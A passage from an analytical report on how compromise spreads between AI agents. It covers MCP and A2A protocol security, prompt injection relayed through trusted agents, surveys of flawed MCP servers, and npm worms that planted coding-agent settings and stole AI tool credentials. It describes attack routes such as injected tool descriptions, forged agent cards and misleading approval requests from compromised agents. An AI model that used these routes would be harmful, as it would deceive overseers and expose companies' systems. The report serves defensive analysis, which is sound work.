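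Anthropic also grouped similar calls and scored each group from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to act without human direction. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit had an average autonomy of 7.7 and a risk of 2.2, while agents retrieving patients' medical records on request had an autonomy of 3.2 and a risk of 4.4. These scores suggest that the trading agents worked with little supervision and the medical ones mostly followed instructions. But Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and some of the calls in its sample may have come from tests. The groups show that developers have given agents such tools, but not how many agents have them or whether those agents affect one another.

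More detail is available for programming because Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had switched from approving actions to watching for problems. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for an unwatched agent to change many shared files.

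The sector shares are almost a year old, and Anthropic has not repeated the count by sector in its later research. The field is growing quickly, with the number of public tools up 36-fold in the year before February 2026. One later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on interviews at 58 companies about changes in jobs and workplaces.

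### How companies arrange their agents

Neither Stein nor Anthropic could see how agents were connected inside a company. Reid and colleagues asked companies about this directly and found few deliberate connections between agents. They name ten people they consulted, so their findings are closer to informed impressions than to survey results.

Two arrangements of agents are common. In the first, agents help a company's own staff write code, do research or organise their calendars, and a person or an automatic test can check the result. Each agent usually works for one person and interacts with other agents only through shared files. Coding is the main exception, because a commercial coding agent may start several worker agents and divide a task among them.

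In the second arrangement, a tightly restricted agent deals with customers or processes the documents they submit. Some of these systems have several parts, such as a router that passes billing questions to a billing agent. The router normally hands over the whole conversation and stops, and often only one agent is active at a time. An attacker's text could reach the billing agent as part of that conversation, but the hand-off runs in one direction and ends after a step or two, so a compromise can spread to few other agents.

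The small number of deliberate connections between agents helps contain harm, but it may grow. Reid and colleagues expect companies to connect agents across departments once the efficiency gains justify it. They also describe live systems in which an agent deals with a person at an outside company. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, who are currently represented by people. If the suppliers adopt agents too, Walmart's agents will be dealing with other companies' agents without any change on Walmart's side.

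### Three tiers of control

Whether somebody can cut a link between two agents depends on who controls each agent. Reid and colleagues therefore divide systems of agents into three tiers, according to the least amount of common control that covers all the agents in the system.

In some deployments, **one organisation** governs every agent, as with a company's internal help desk or its own team of coding agents. The organisation can change any agent's permissions, read all the logs and switch the whole system off. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance.

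In some settings, **several organisations run their own agents under shared rules**, set by a contract or a platform's terms. Examples include a marketplace where sellers' agents set prices, and an open-source project whose contributors use coding agents. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance. If one member's agent is compromised, the other members can't inspect or repair it. They can refuse its messages or ask the platform to suspend it, but tracing the damage requires logs from different organisations, and those logs may not be compatible.

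In **open environments**, agents meet on the public internet with no common authority. Examples include a personal assistant that uses an unfamiliar website and an agent that picks a tool from a public directory. An operator can restrict its own agent and treat everything from outside as untrusted, but nobody can order the repair of every compromised agent.

The tiers affect the reproduction number mainly through the time until repair. An organisation that runs all the agents can stop them as soon as it notices a problem. In a federated system, the repair may have to wait for another company to act, and in an open environment it may never happen. The tier does not determine how many contacts agents have or how often a contact spreads harm. A badly designed internal system with powerful shared credentials could spread harm faster than an open one in which agents distrust each other.

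A system can also move to another tier without its owner choosing to move it. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it governs every agent in its customer service system when some customers have started sending their own. The company is then connected to agents it knows nothing about. Consumers can adopt such agents quickly because they don't need a risk department's approval.

### What these figures leave out

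The amount of tool use doesn't determine the number of links between agents. Suppose 20 agents can all read and edit one shared document. Each can affect the 19 others, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 one-way links. If each agent has its own document instead, there are no links. Both groups might install the same editing tool 20 times and make the same number of calls, so a census of tools or a sample of calls could give the same result for both.

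Counting links between agents requires recording what each agent writes and which other agents read it. Anthropic cannot do this for its customers because it has no reliable way to tell which API calls belong to the same agent session, let alone whether two customers' agents use the same file. A company could use its logs to count links among its own agents, but it would miss links to other companies' agents.

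General-purpose tools also make it harder to assign downloads to sectors. A browser tool, for example, can serve a programmer, a travel agent or a hospital clerk equally well. Over the whole period, general-purpose tools made up 45% of the downloads in Stein's data, and tools for computing occupations made up 92%. These shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of downloads were general-purpose tools that Stein counted under computing. Software's lead in downloads may thus include a good deal of work in other sectors, and Stein expects counts of tools to become less informative about sectors as general-purpose tools spread.

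The census also covers only public tools, so it would miss private connections to internal records, which banks and hospitals have good reasons to build. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) provides a check from outside the census for finance. It reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee indicated on 1 April that financial firms' use of agentic tools was still limited. None of these sources includes a comparable statement about hospitals.

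Software's share also varies a lot with the unit of measurement. In figures Stein collects from several providers, computing work makes up 92% of tool downloads, 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, and 30% of requests to Comet, Perplexity's web-browsing agent. Counting tool calls particularly favours software, because a programming task can involve hundreds of small edits while a refund may need two or three calls. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents about where they deployed them. Of the 69 who answered, 48% named technology and 44% named finance and banking. Software probably has the most agent activity, but its lead in the number of deployments may be much smaller than its lead in downloads.

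### The six sectors compared

Neither count has a separate category for two of the six sectors, AI companies' research systems and personal assistants. The research systems are mostly internal, and personal assistants span several fields because they handle email, shopping and travel.

The best public figures for AI companies come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. These agents take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings, so they share at least some channels. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have built tools to monitor the agents, but people clearly cannot review every action. Anthropic uses agents unusually heavily, so its figures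 may not hold for other AI companies.

The table combines these findings. Where no source assigns a sector to a tier, the entry is an inference from how that sector's agents usually work.

| Sector | What is known | Tier of control | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Stein found 67% of public tools and 90% of downloads here, and Anthropic nearly half of tool calls. Coding agents start worker agents and share codebases. | All three: company code, joint open-source projects and public software libraries | How often one agent uses code that another agent wrote |
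| AI companies' research systems | At Anthropic, agents work six hours for every hour an employee works, according to Wilmers and colleagues. | Mainly one organisation | How many agents can reach each other, and what other AI companies do |
| Customer service | SME Pilot gives 2.2% of Anthropic's tool calls. Reid and colleagues found mostly single agents with simple hand-offs. | One organisation, until customers or suppliers send their own agents | How many customers use agents, and how many companies rely on the same supplier |
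| Trading | Stein found 1,578 servers with payment tools. Anthropic saw agents trading cryptocurrency with high autonomy, possibly in simulations. | Several organisations under a market's rules, with some open cryptocurrency systems | What share of real trades agents make, and how alike their strategies are |
| Medicine | Stein found about 1% of public tools and under 1% of downloads. Anthropic saw agents retrieving patient records, mostly under instruction. | Probably one organisation, for agents inside a single hospital | How many private systems exist, and whether their agents write to records that other agents read |
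| Personal assistants | Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have begun to use companies' customer services. | Open environments | How many assistants are running, and how often they meet other agents |

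## What do the agent protocols share, and what do they leave unchecked?

Agents in all six sectors can connect through the same two protocols, MCP for tools and data and A2A for other agents. Developers can also build multi-agent systems on MCP alone, as Microsoft (2025) described. Both protocols can help an agent confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but they can't confirm that the sender is uncompromised or that the message is safe to follow.

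In an invented example, a wholesaler's accounts agent receives an invoice from a haulage company. It looks up the order in the wholesaler's document store through MCP, then asks the haulage company's agent through A2A whether the goods arrived.

### One tool call under MCP

The document store has an MCP server, and a client in the accounts agent's harness sends requests to it. Someone at the wholesaler has usually entered the server's address in advance. An encrypted web connection confirms that the client has reached that address, but not that the people who run the server are honest.

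The client first asks which tools are available. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 specification, the server replies with each tool's name, description and required inputs. It may add annotations, which are labels for how a tool behaves, such as whether it only reads data. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers described this rule as a compromise that leaves each client to decide how much weight to give an annotation. The model also reads the tool's description, so a prompt injection there can reach the agent before it uses the tool. Because a server may change its list at any time, a check of its tools is weak evidence about what it will offer months later.

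Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes access checks optional. If the document store uses them, it refuses the client's first request and points it to an authorization server, a service that asks the user for approval and issues a token. The client sends this token with every later request. The document store must check that the token names it as the intended recipient, and must not accept or pass on any other token. A stolen token therefore won't work on the agent's other servers if they follow the same rule. Servers that run on the user's own computer usually skip these steps and take credentials from the computer's settings.

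The token also carries scopes, which are permissions such as reading files. The client should ask for as few as possible. If the accounts agent later needs to correct a file, the server rejects the request and names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. Keeping the old scopes spares the user repeated interruptions, but the agent's permissions accumulate as it works, so an attacker who takes it over later in the day may gain more of them.

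The client now sends the tool's name and the order number. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but doesn't require it.

Finally, the server returns the order, and the client passes it to the model. If the server has published a template for its results, the client should check them against it. This check can catch an account number with a missing digit, but not a wrong account number of the right length. It also cannot distinguish a delivery note from a prompt injection, since both are text. The specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" but gives no test for when text is clean enough for a model to read. Such a test may be impossible if David C is right that developers may never fully remove prompt injection.

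### One task handed over under A2A

The accounts agent finds the haulage company's agent through its agent card, a file at a fixed address on the company's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for sending it tasks and the kinds of login it accepts. There is no standard registry of agents (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so a company that doesn't already know the right website has to build or buy a catalogue.

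The haulage company can sign its card. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has changed it since. Ghumare describes two attacks on cards. An impostor can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address where tasks are sent, or a card's descriptions can contain a prompt injection. A client that checks signatures against the haulage company's key can catch the impostor, but not an injection that the company's own compromised system wrote before signing. Ghumare also advises companies to decide separately whether they would trust the signer with the work.

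The accounts agent obtains a credential outside A2A and sends it with each request. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the credential travels in the web connection and that the message itself does not identify the caller. The haulage agent must check that the caller is allowed to perform the operation, but the haulage agent's owner decides what each caller may do.

An A2A request is ordinary text, such as a question about whether order 4417 arrived on Tuesday. A2A gives the task an identifier and a status, but AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that a request has no field for naming the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity systems for agents, has an interest in pointing out gaps, but this one matters for containment. An MCP call names its tool, so a company can block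 a dangerous tool with a simple filter. A filter between two A2A agents would have to interpret the message, which is the step where language models go wrong. AGNTCY suggests an extension that would let the caller declare the operation. Nobody has registered one so far, and the receiving agent would still have to check that the declaration matched the work.

Suppose the haulage agent needs a signed delivery slip that it isn't allowed to open. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, A2A has let an agent pause a task and ask for authorization. If the accounts agent can't grant it, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until a person decides. The protocol doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It does forbid agents to treat the pause as permission, or to assume that a credential they receive during the pause also covers later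 messages. Ghumare adds that the credential should be sent through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain can read it.

A pause for approval gives a person a chance to stop a bad request. But the requesting agent writes the explanation that the person reads, and a compromised agent could write a misleading one. AGNTCY argues that the approver needs to see both the original objective and the specific action. Seeing both would help the approver catch a request to delete a database during a delivery check, but it would help much less with a plausible request to open one more file.

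When the haulage agent finishes, its answer goes back to the accounts agent as more text for the model. The login and encryption can show that the answer came from the haulage company, but not whether the goods arrived.

### Why a valid identity does not stop a compromised agent

A prompt injection changes what an agent does without changing its keys, its card or its place in the company's records. If the haulage agent reads a poisoned document and then sends false information about the delivery, its messages still pass every identity check. The check may even make things worse if the receiving agent has instructions to trust partners whose identity it has confirmed. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency similarly considers authentication and input checks still necessary, but not adequate against the new risks of systems in which agents can call new tools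 while they run.

Identity still helps with containment. The wholesaler can use it to identify whose messages to refuse once someone has discovered the compromise, and it keeps out attackers who have no valid credential. It can lower the reproduction number by shortening the time until repair, but it does little to lower the chance that a message from a compromised partner succeeds.

The damage also depends on how much authority one agent passes to another. AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent holds for every task, from authority tied to one task. Suppose the accounts agent may pay any of 300 suppliers up to £10,000 each, and it asks a payments agent to pay the haulage company £900. An attacker who fools the payments agent could move up to £3 million if the accounts agent has passed on its standing authority, but at most £900 if it has passed on authority for this payment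 only.

Long chains increase the risk. Suppose five agents pass along the same broad authority, and an attacker has a 2% chance of fooling each one. If the agents fail independently, the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. The chance would be lower if they all ran the same model, because they would tend to fail together.

AGNTCY's current system lets administrators decide which tools an agent may use and which need approval. It checks these rules at every call, so a company that discovers a compromise can cut an agent off without waiting for its token to expire. But the rules are set for each agent rather than each task. AGNTCY has outlined a token that would name the task, the permitted action and each agent in the chain, and would expire with the task, but it doesn't issue such tokens yet. Until they are common, each company has to limit delegated authority itself,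 and its partners have no standard way to check how well it does this.

### Instructions that move between trusted agents

In October 2026 the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin showed how a prompt injection could enter one component and pass to others as an ordinary work instruction. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through trusted MCP connections"), reports that Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting. The attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach something available only through another protocol, while each component does its normal job.

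In the invented example, a false instruction could reach the accounts agent over A2A, and the agent could then carry it out over MCP with its own token. The document store would receive a valid request from a known agent and could not detect that the instruction came from outside the company.

Antipov's headline overstates the findings. "Infection" suggests that each compromised agent goes on to compromise others, but the article describes instructions passing along a chain, without measuring how often the next agent obeys or mentioning any victims. Alongside the demonstration, the article describes flaws in two servers. One, in Google's MCP Toolbox, could make the server contact internal systems or outside addresses. Google rated it 8 out of 10 for severity and has fixed it. The other, in a data-export server from the security company Rapid7, scored 2.7. Each flaw is specific to one product,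 and an attacker would still need a trusting agent to turn either into a route between agents.

Antipov advises treating messages from other agents as untrusted and requiring separate authorization for sensitive actions. This is sensible, though a company that follows it strictly loses some of the convenience that led it to connect its agents.

### How many MCP servers have flaws

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of about 19,000 public MCP server projects contain exploitable flaws. They had an AI agent search the code, and it reported 17,558 flaws. A second pass with the same model kept just over 15,000. They drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent running a different model, which kept 438. They then checked those 438 by hand and found that 93 were real.

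The estimate is less certain than its range suggests. Oliveira and Fiser take the share of reported flaws that were real, 93 of 2,287 or 4.1%, and apply it to 19,000 projects to get a central figure of about 770. But this is a share of reported flaws, not of projects. Applied to the 15,000 reported flaws, it gives about 610 real ones. The number of affected projects is probably lower, because the 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 projects. However, the second agent may have rejected real flaws, and Oliveira and Fiser allow for it having missed up to 40% of them. A reasonable estimate is a few hundred to a thousand flawed projects, and nobody knows how many of those are in use.

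These figures also leave out the most common weakness, the lack of login or access checks. Most MCP servers have none of their own, so Oliveira and Fiser decided not to count this as a flaw. It may be harmless when only the owner's computer can reach the server, but it is a serious gap when several agents share the server. *Tools* explains that a server may give an agent a reference number for something it has stored, such as a shopping basket, and that without a login anyone who has the number can use the basket. An agent that quotes the number in a message to another agent therefore gives that agent access, perhaps by accident.

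About 43% of the projects with confirmed flaws showed signs of AI-written code, compared with an estimate of at least 20% for all the projects. This fits the concern that coding agents pass errors to agents in other sectors through the tools they help write. However, project size may explain some of the difference, because a big project is more likely to contain both a flaw and the signs of AI-written code, which include emoji and many error-handling blocks.

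A Rapid7 researcher examined what working MCP servers are designed to do, with more reassuring results. Running arbitrary code was the rarest ability, and most servers did familiar things, such as reading files or querying databases, that carried little risk on their own. The risk came from combinations, which a survey that examines servers one at a time will miss. For example, an agent with one tool that fetches web pages and another that saves files can copy an attacker's text into a file that other agents read.

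Coalition for Secure AI (2026) reports data leaks and several critical flaws in systems that use MCP. In one case from September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, had begun secretly copying outgoing messages to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked normally. A login check would not have helped, because users had installed the package themselves and given it access to their email. The tool caused the harm directly, without any need for agents to infect one another.

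The July version of the MCP specification requires servers to check inputs, control access and limit how often agents call tools. But a developer can ignore these requirements and still have a working server, and the flaws reported in the surveys suggest that some do. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft apparently by the same researcher as the October work, argues that the specification contains no binding security requirements, which is too strong a claim for the July version.

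### Is one standard safer than many?

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which launched in December 2025 and which the Linux Foundation hosts. A2A joined MCP there on 17 August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation had 247 members that month, including newcomers Visa and Wells Fargo, according to Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). It looks after the specifications and other open-source projects, but the companies that run agents decide when to update them.

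Critics of a single standard worry that one flaw could affect everyone who uses it. MCP's main software libraries get more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The number of users is far smaller because automated systems download the same library repeatedly, but an error in one of these libraries could still cause failures in every sector.

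A shared standard also makes agents cheaper to connect. If ten products each need a custom connection to every other, developers have to build 45 connections (10 × 9 ÷ 2). With a common protocol, each product needs only one implementation, so companies will probably connect agents they would otherwise have kept separate. Logins are getting easier too. According to AGNTCY, a company has traditionally had to register each of its agents with each partner. A newer method, which MCP now recommends, lets an agent identify itself through a web address without registering first. This gives more agents a verifiable identity, but it also removes some of the effort that limited the number of links.

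Supporters reply that ten implementations are easier to secure than 45 connections, many of which nobody would review. A common standard also lets experts find a weakness once and write one fix for everybody. The July release of MCP is a good test of this argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announcement describes a weakness that could make a client confuse one authorization server with another. The new specification requires clients to check which server sent a reply, and the maintainers updated four of the main libraries on the same day.

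The fix became available to everyone at once, but some systems adopted it later than others. Authorization servers should now identify themselves in their replies, but they don't have to yet. If a server sends no identification and has never announced that it does, the client continues without the check. The older registration method also still works, and the maintainers promise to keep features for at least twelve months after marking them as outdated. A2A's JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months after the A2A specification did. Companies need this time to avoid breaking working systems, but it also gives attackers more time to act.

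A single standard is probably the safer choice for logins, tokens and other things that ordinary software can check, because small teams often get these wrong and benefit greatly from a tested library. The argument is much weaker for prompt injection, which no update to either protocol can fix, though a standard could still help indirectly. The July version of MCP puts the tool's name in a part of the request that network filters can read easily, so a company could block a compromised tool for all its agents with one rule.

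### Which sectors use A2A?

No public figures appear to exist for A2A use by sector. The most commonly cited number comes from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), which reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. Support can mean anything from running agents on A2A every day to endorsing the project. The foundation announced the figure in April and was still giving it in August, so it doesn't show whether use has grown since.

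The Linux Foundation says organisations use A2A in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but it doesn't count the agents or tasks in any of these fields. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) adds mobile platforms. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, its operating system's built-in assistant, with agents inside apps, and the messaging app WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that people can use them to start messages and calls. Neither source mentions hospitals. Both sources come from organisations that promote the protocol, and Reid and colleagues found few deliberate connections between agents in mid-2026. Many of A2A's 150 supporters may therefore not yet use it for much.

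## How has compromise spread in software development?

Coding agents can harm one another without A2A or any other deliberate connection, because they build on the same public code. An agent that writes a program usually downloads packages of ready-made software from a registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. It also reads and edits repositories, the project folders that programmers share on GitHub. If an agent publishes a new version of a package, agents at unrelated companies may install it the same day. Since September 2025, a family of worms has repeatedly spread this way.

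### How a package worm spreads

Most packages rely on other packages, so an agent often installs code that nobody at its company chose. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) gives the example of ESLint, a popular tool that checks JavaScript for mistakes. ESLint relies, through two other packages, on keyv, a small library for storing data. When attackers poisoned keyv in August 2026, very few of the victims had installed it directly.

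Coding agents also tend to work with their users' credentials. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, told VentureBeat (2026) that these tools "have access to the same secrets a developer does". For some developers, those secrets include credentials for publishing new versions of a package.

A package worm needs the right to publish packages to spread. It starts with one poisoned package. When a developer, an automated build server or an agent installs that package, the malware searches the machine for credentials. If it finds one that can publish, it adds itself to the other packages the victim controls and publishes new versions of them. The packages still work, so the people who install them next have little reason to notice.

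Suppose 1,000 machines install a poisoned package, and five of them each hold a credential that can publish 20 packages. The worm steals credentials from five publishers and poisons 100 more packages. It may also steal passwords from the other 995 machines, but it can't publish anything from them. It spreads further only if other people with publishing rights install some of the 100 packages. A count of packages therefore shows how much code the worm poisoned, but overstates how often it moved from one publisher to another.

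### Shai-Hulud in 2025

GitHub, which owns npm, learned of a worm called Shai-Hulud on 14 September 2025 and removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cyber security agency, gives the same figure. CISA got it from security companies, so GitHub's record of what it removed is the better evidence. The victims included the security company CrowdStrike, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

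Neither GitHub nor CISA mentions AI agents. The worm stole developers' credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services, and its loop did not use a language model.

A more destructive version followed in November. WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), a notice from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, describes the same method of taking over the accounts of maintainers, the people who look after packages. The only count for this wave, 796 packages, comes from *Major Web Attacks* by the security company DefendEdge.

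### AI libraries in spring 2026

Smaller but more frequent waves, which the attackers called Mini Shai-Hulud, began on 29 April 2026. This date comes from the security company Socket, cited in Heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026). Socket suspects a group named TeamPCP. Packages related to the software company SAP were among those compromised early.

The wave that reached AI libraries began on 11 May with TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. The worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. Within 48 hours it had spread to 172 packages on npm and PyPI, according to a count by the security company Mend, cited by VentureBeat. It had crossed from JavaScript to Python, which developers use for much of their AI software.

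The compromised packages included libraries from Mistral AI, which connect programs to the French company's models, and from Guardrails AI, which check what a model takes in and produces. VentureBeat reports that Mistral said in an advisory that the poisoned npm packages were available for about three hours. An affected developer's device was involved, but Mistral found no compromise of its infrastructure. PyPI quarantined the poisoned Python version.

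Developers build agents with libraries like these, so a poisoned version can put malware on the machine where an agent runs, next to the keys the agent uses to reach its model and data. If many agents installed the same poisoned library, that alone would be a common-cause failure rather than spread between agents. No account of the May wave traces harm from one agent's machine to a package that another agent installed.

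*Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (VPN Central, 2026) reports that another wave on 19 May hit 323 packages by Socket's count. In the same month, people who claimed links to TeamPCP published the worm's source code, so later waves may be the work of other groups.

Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company and one of the victims, says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attackers reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. It also hired the security company Mandiant for an independent audit. One company's review can't represent all the victims, but it shows that a stolen developer credential doesn't always give attackers access to everything else.

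### ChainDrop in August 2026

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintained keyv and several related packages. Likhith (2026) reconstructs the day in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, written for the security company StepSecurity. The first poisoned version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC. Three minutes later the worm had spread to an unrelated package, and by 13:20 it had reached 433 packages besides the 11 that the attacker had poisoned through the maintainer's account.

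Three minutes is very little time for an outside user to install keyv and have a credential stolen, so the attacker may have started with some credentials from earlier thefts. In that case, not all of the 433 packages trace back to keyv.

The packages were also concentrated among a few owners. All but 26 carried one of 14 publisher names, and three of those names accounted for 293 packages, or about two thirds. ServiceTitan, which makes software for tradespeople, had 141. The worm therefore probably stole credentials from a few dozen publishers at most.

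Microsoft, which owns GitHub, broadly confirms that the attack affected more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers. It also describes a repeating loop in which one stolen publishing credential led to malicious releases of every package the victim could publish. ChainDrop therefore spread from victim to victim, since disconnecting the first infected machines in time would have kept many of the later packages clean. A company that installed keyv but had nothing to publish was instead harmed by a faulty shared component.

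### The October 2026 campaign

By October the commentator Trent (2026) described such attacks as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. That month's case was much smaller but relied more on coding assistants. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) summarises an analysis by the security company JFrog, which found malicious settings in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 genuine owners. The malware could start when someone opened one of these repositories in the coding agents Claude Code or Gemini CLI, or in the code editors Cursor or VS Code.

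Another security company, SafeDep, had reported the campaign a few days earlier, when it looked like a trial run with no real victims. JFrog then found that the attackers had been hijacking accounts since July and had altered many repositories at once in late September. Nobody knows how many developers opened an affected project. A small worm can last much longer than a large one. This campaign went largely unnoticed for about three months, while ChainDrop drew a public alarm within an hour.

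### Packages, versions and downloads

Reports on these waves often mix up the number of packages with the number of versions. A package such as keyv has many versions, and a worm can poison several of them. The table covers the waves for which a source gives both counts.

| Wave | Packages | Malicious versions | Versions per package | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 May 2026 | 172 | 403 | 2.3 | Mend, in VentureBeat |
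| 19 May 2026 | 323 | 639 | 2.0 | Socket, in VPN Central |
| ChainDrop, 4 August 2026 | 444 | 2,212 | 5.0 | Likhith |

JFrog counted 82 versions of 25 packages in the October campaign, but some of these were harmless decoys, and it confirmed malicious versions of only 15 packages.

ChainDrop has the highest ratio of versions to packages because the worm republished many old versions of the packages it reached, according to SecurityWeek. Its coverage also confused the two counts the most. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives the number of versions as the number of packages in its title. Its text quotes the security company Aikido as finding 868 packages and 1,381 versions, while ITPro gives Aikido's count as 444 packages and the same 1,381 versions. CSA Singapore's government notice, *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud"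 Worm)* (2026), correctly refers to more than 1,300 versions.

The best available figure is 444 packages, because Likhith breaks it down by owner and says the count ended at 18:10 UTC on the first day. The worm was still publishing then, so the final total may be higher. The figure of 868 could come from a later count, but the difference remains unexplained.

According to Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), about ten core packages account for ChainDrop's widely quoted two billion monthly installs, rather than the hundreds that the worm reached later. Likhith's figures for the first 11 packages support this, adding up to 515 million downloads a week, or about 2.2 billion a month. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) gives a lower figure of 1.3 billion.

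Both figures describe the packages' normal traffic, and most of those downloads did not include the malicious versions. keyv had about 154 million downloads a week, or about 1.5 million in the 100 minutes before npm made an older version the default again. That is an upper limit on the downloads that could have carried the worm in this period, because many projects are set to install a particular older version.

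Direct sightings of the worm are far fewer than downloads. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the worm run in 10 environments. It also found 453 public repositories, across five GitHub accounts, that matched the way the worm stores stolen data. One company sees only part of the internet, so the real number of infections lies between these sightings and the download figures, and nobody has narrowed that range.

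The concentration of downloads may also have limited the outbreak. The worm reached many publishers through keyv, which was a hub. Most of the packages it poisoned next had far fewer users, so each gave it fewer chances to find another credential.

### What the coding agents did

The clearest role for agents was restarting malware. Many coding tools read a project's settings when they open it, and some settings make the tool run a command. In the May, August and October waves, the attackers planted settings that started their malware. Removing the poisoned package left these settings in place, so the malware could start again the next time somebody opened the project.

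Opening a copied project was enough to trigger the attack. Marinho points out that this could affect a security engineer who downloaded the code to investigate, or an AI agent that opened the folder to explore it. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, also lists coding agents among the possible triggers.

This route differs from prompt injection because the command runs in the harness before the model has read anything. Even a model that resisted every malicious instruction would therefore give no protection, and the experiments on persuasion between agents provide little evidence about it.

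In August, the route through agents may have barely worked. Unit 42 found that, in the sample it studied, the Claude Code setting never reached the malware, while the VS Code setting did. StepSecurity and Marinho describe both settings as working. Unit 42's finding is more specific because it followed each route to the end, but it comes from one sample. Still, it shows that a planted setting is weak evidence that an agent ran the malware.

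Worms also targeted the credentials of AI tools. According to VentureBeat, the May worm stole the settings of two coding agents, Claude Code and Kiro, including the tokens they use to access outside services through MCP. The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* reports that ChainDrop searched for the credentials of several more AI tools. The reports establish the theft but describe no resulting harm to other agents that use the same services.

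The October campaign came closest to steering an agent with written instructions. The attackers planted altered MCP settings and a project rule for Cursor. Cursor passes project rules to its model as written instructions, so the attackers gave text to the model as well as a command to the harness. But malware put the text there, and no other agent had written it.

None of the published accounts of these waves shows one agent persuading another. Investigators studied files, credentials and network traffic, where a persuasive message between agents might leave little trace, so they could have missed one. Public evidence of agents influencing each other comes mostly from AI companies' own systems, including the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

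### Would the worms have spread without agents?

A sceptic could say that this is ordinary malware and agents are incidental to it. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep made the related argument that ChainDrop's methods were nothing new after Shai-Hulud (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*).

The history mostly supports the sceptic. Shai-Hulud poisoned more than 500 packages in 2025 with no known help from agents. In August 2026, ChainDrop again spread mainly through installations and stolen credentials. It would probably have reached nearly the same packages if people had done all the coding agents' work that day, on the same machines and with the same credentials. VS Code, an editor that long predates coding agents, gave the attackers much the same way to restart their malware as the agents did.

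Agents could still make such a worm spread faster. When users let a coding agent run without approving each action, as experienced Claude Code users often do, the agent may install a package that nobody has looked at. An agent can also open more projects in a day than a person would, and each project gives the worm another chance to spread, which raises its reproduction number.

The size of this effect is unknown because there is no public count of what share of the poisoned installations agents began. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) raises the same concern about agents that install code. The flaw it describes, which exposed packages with 10 million downloads, shows how many packages can share one weakness, but not that agents are more likely than people to install a bad version.

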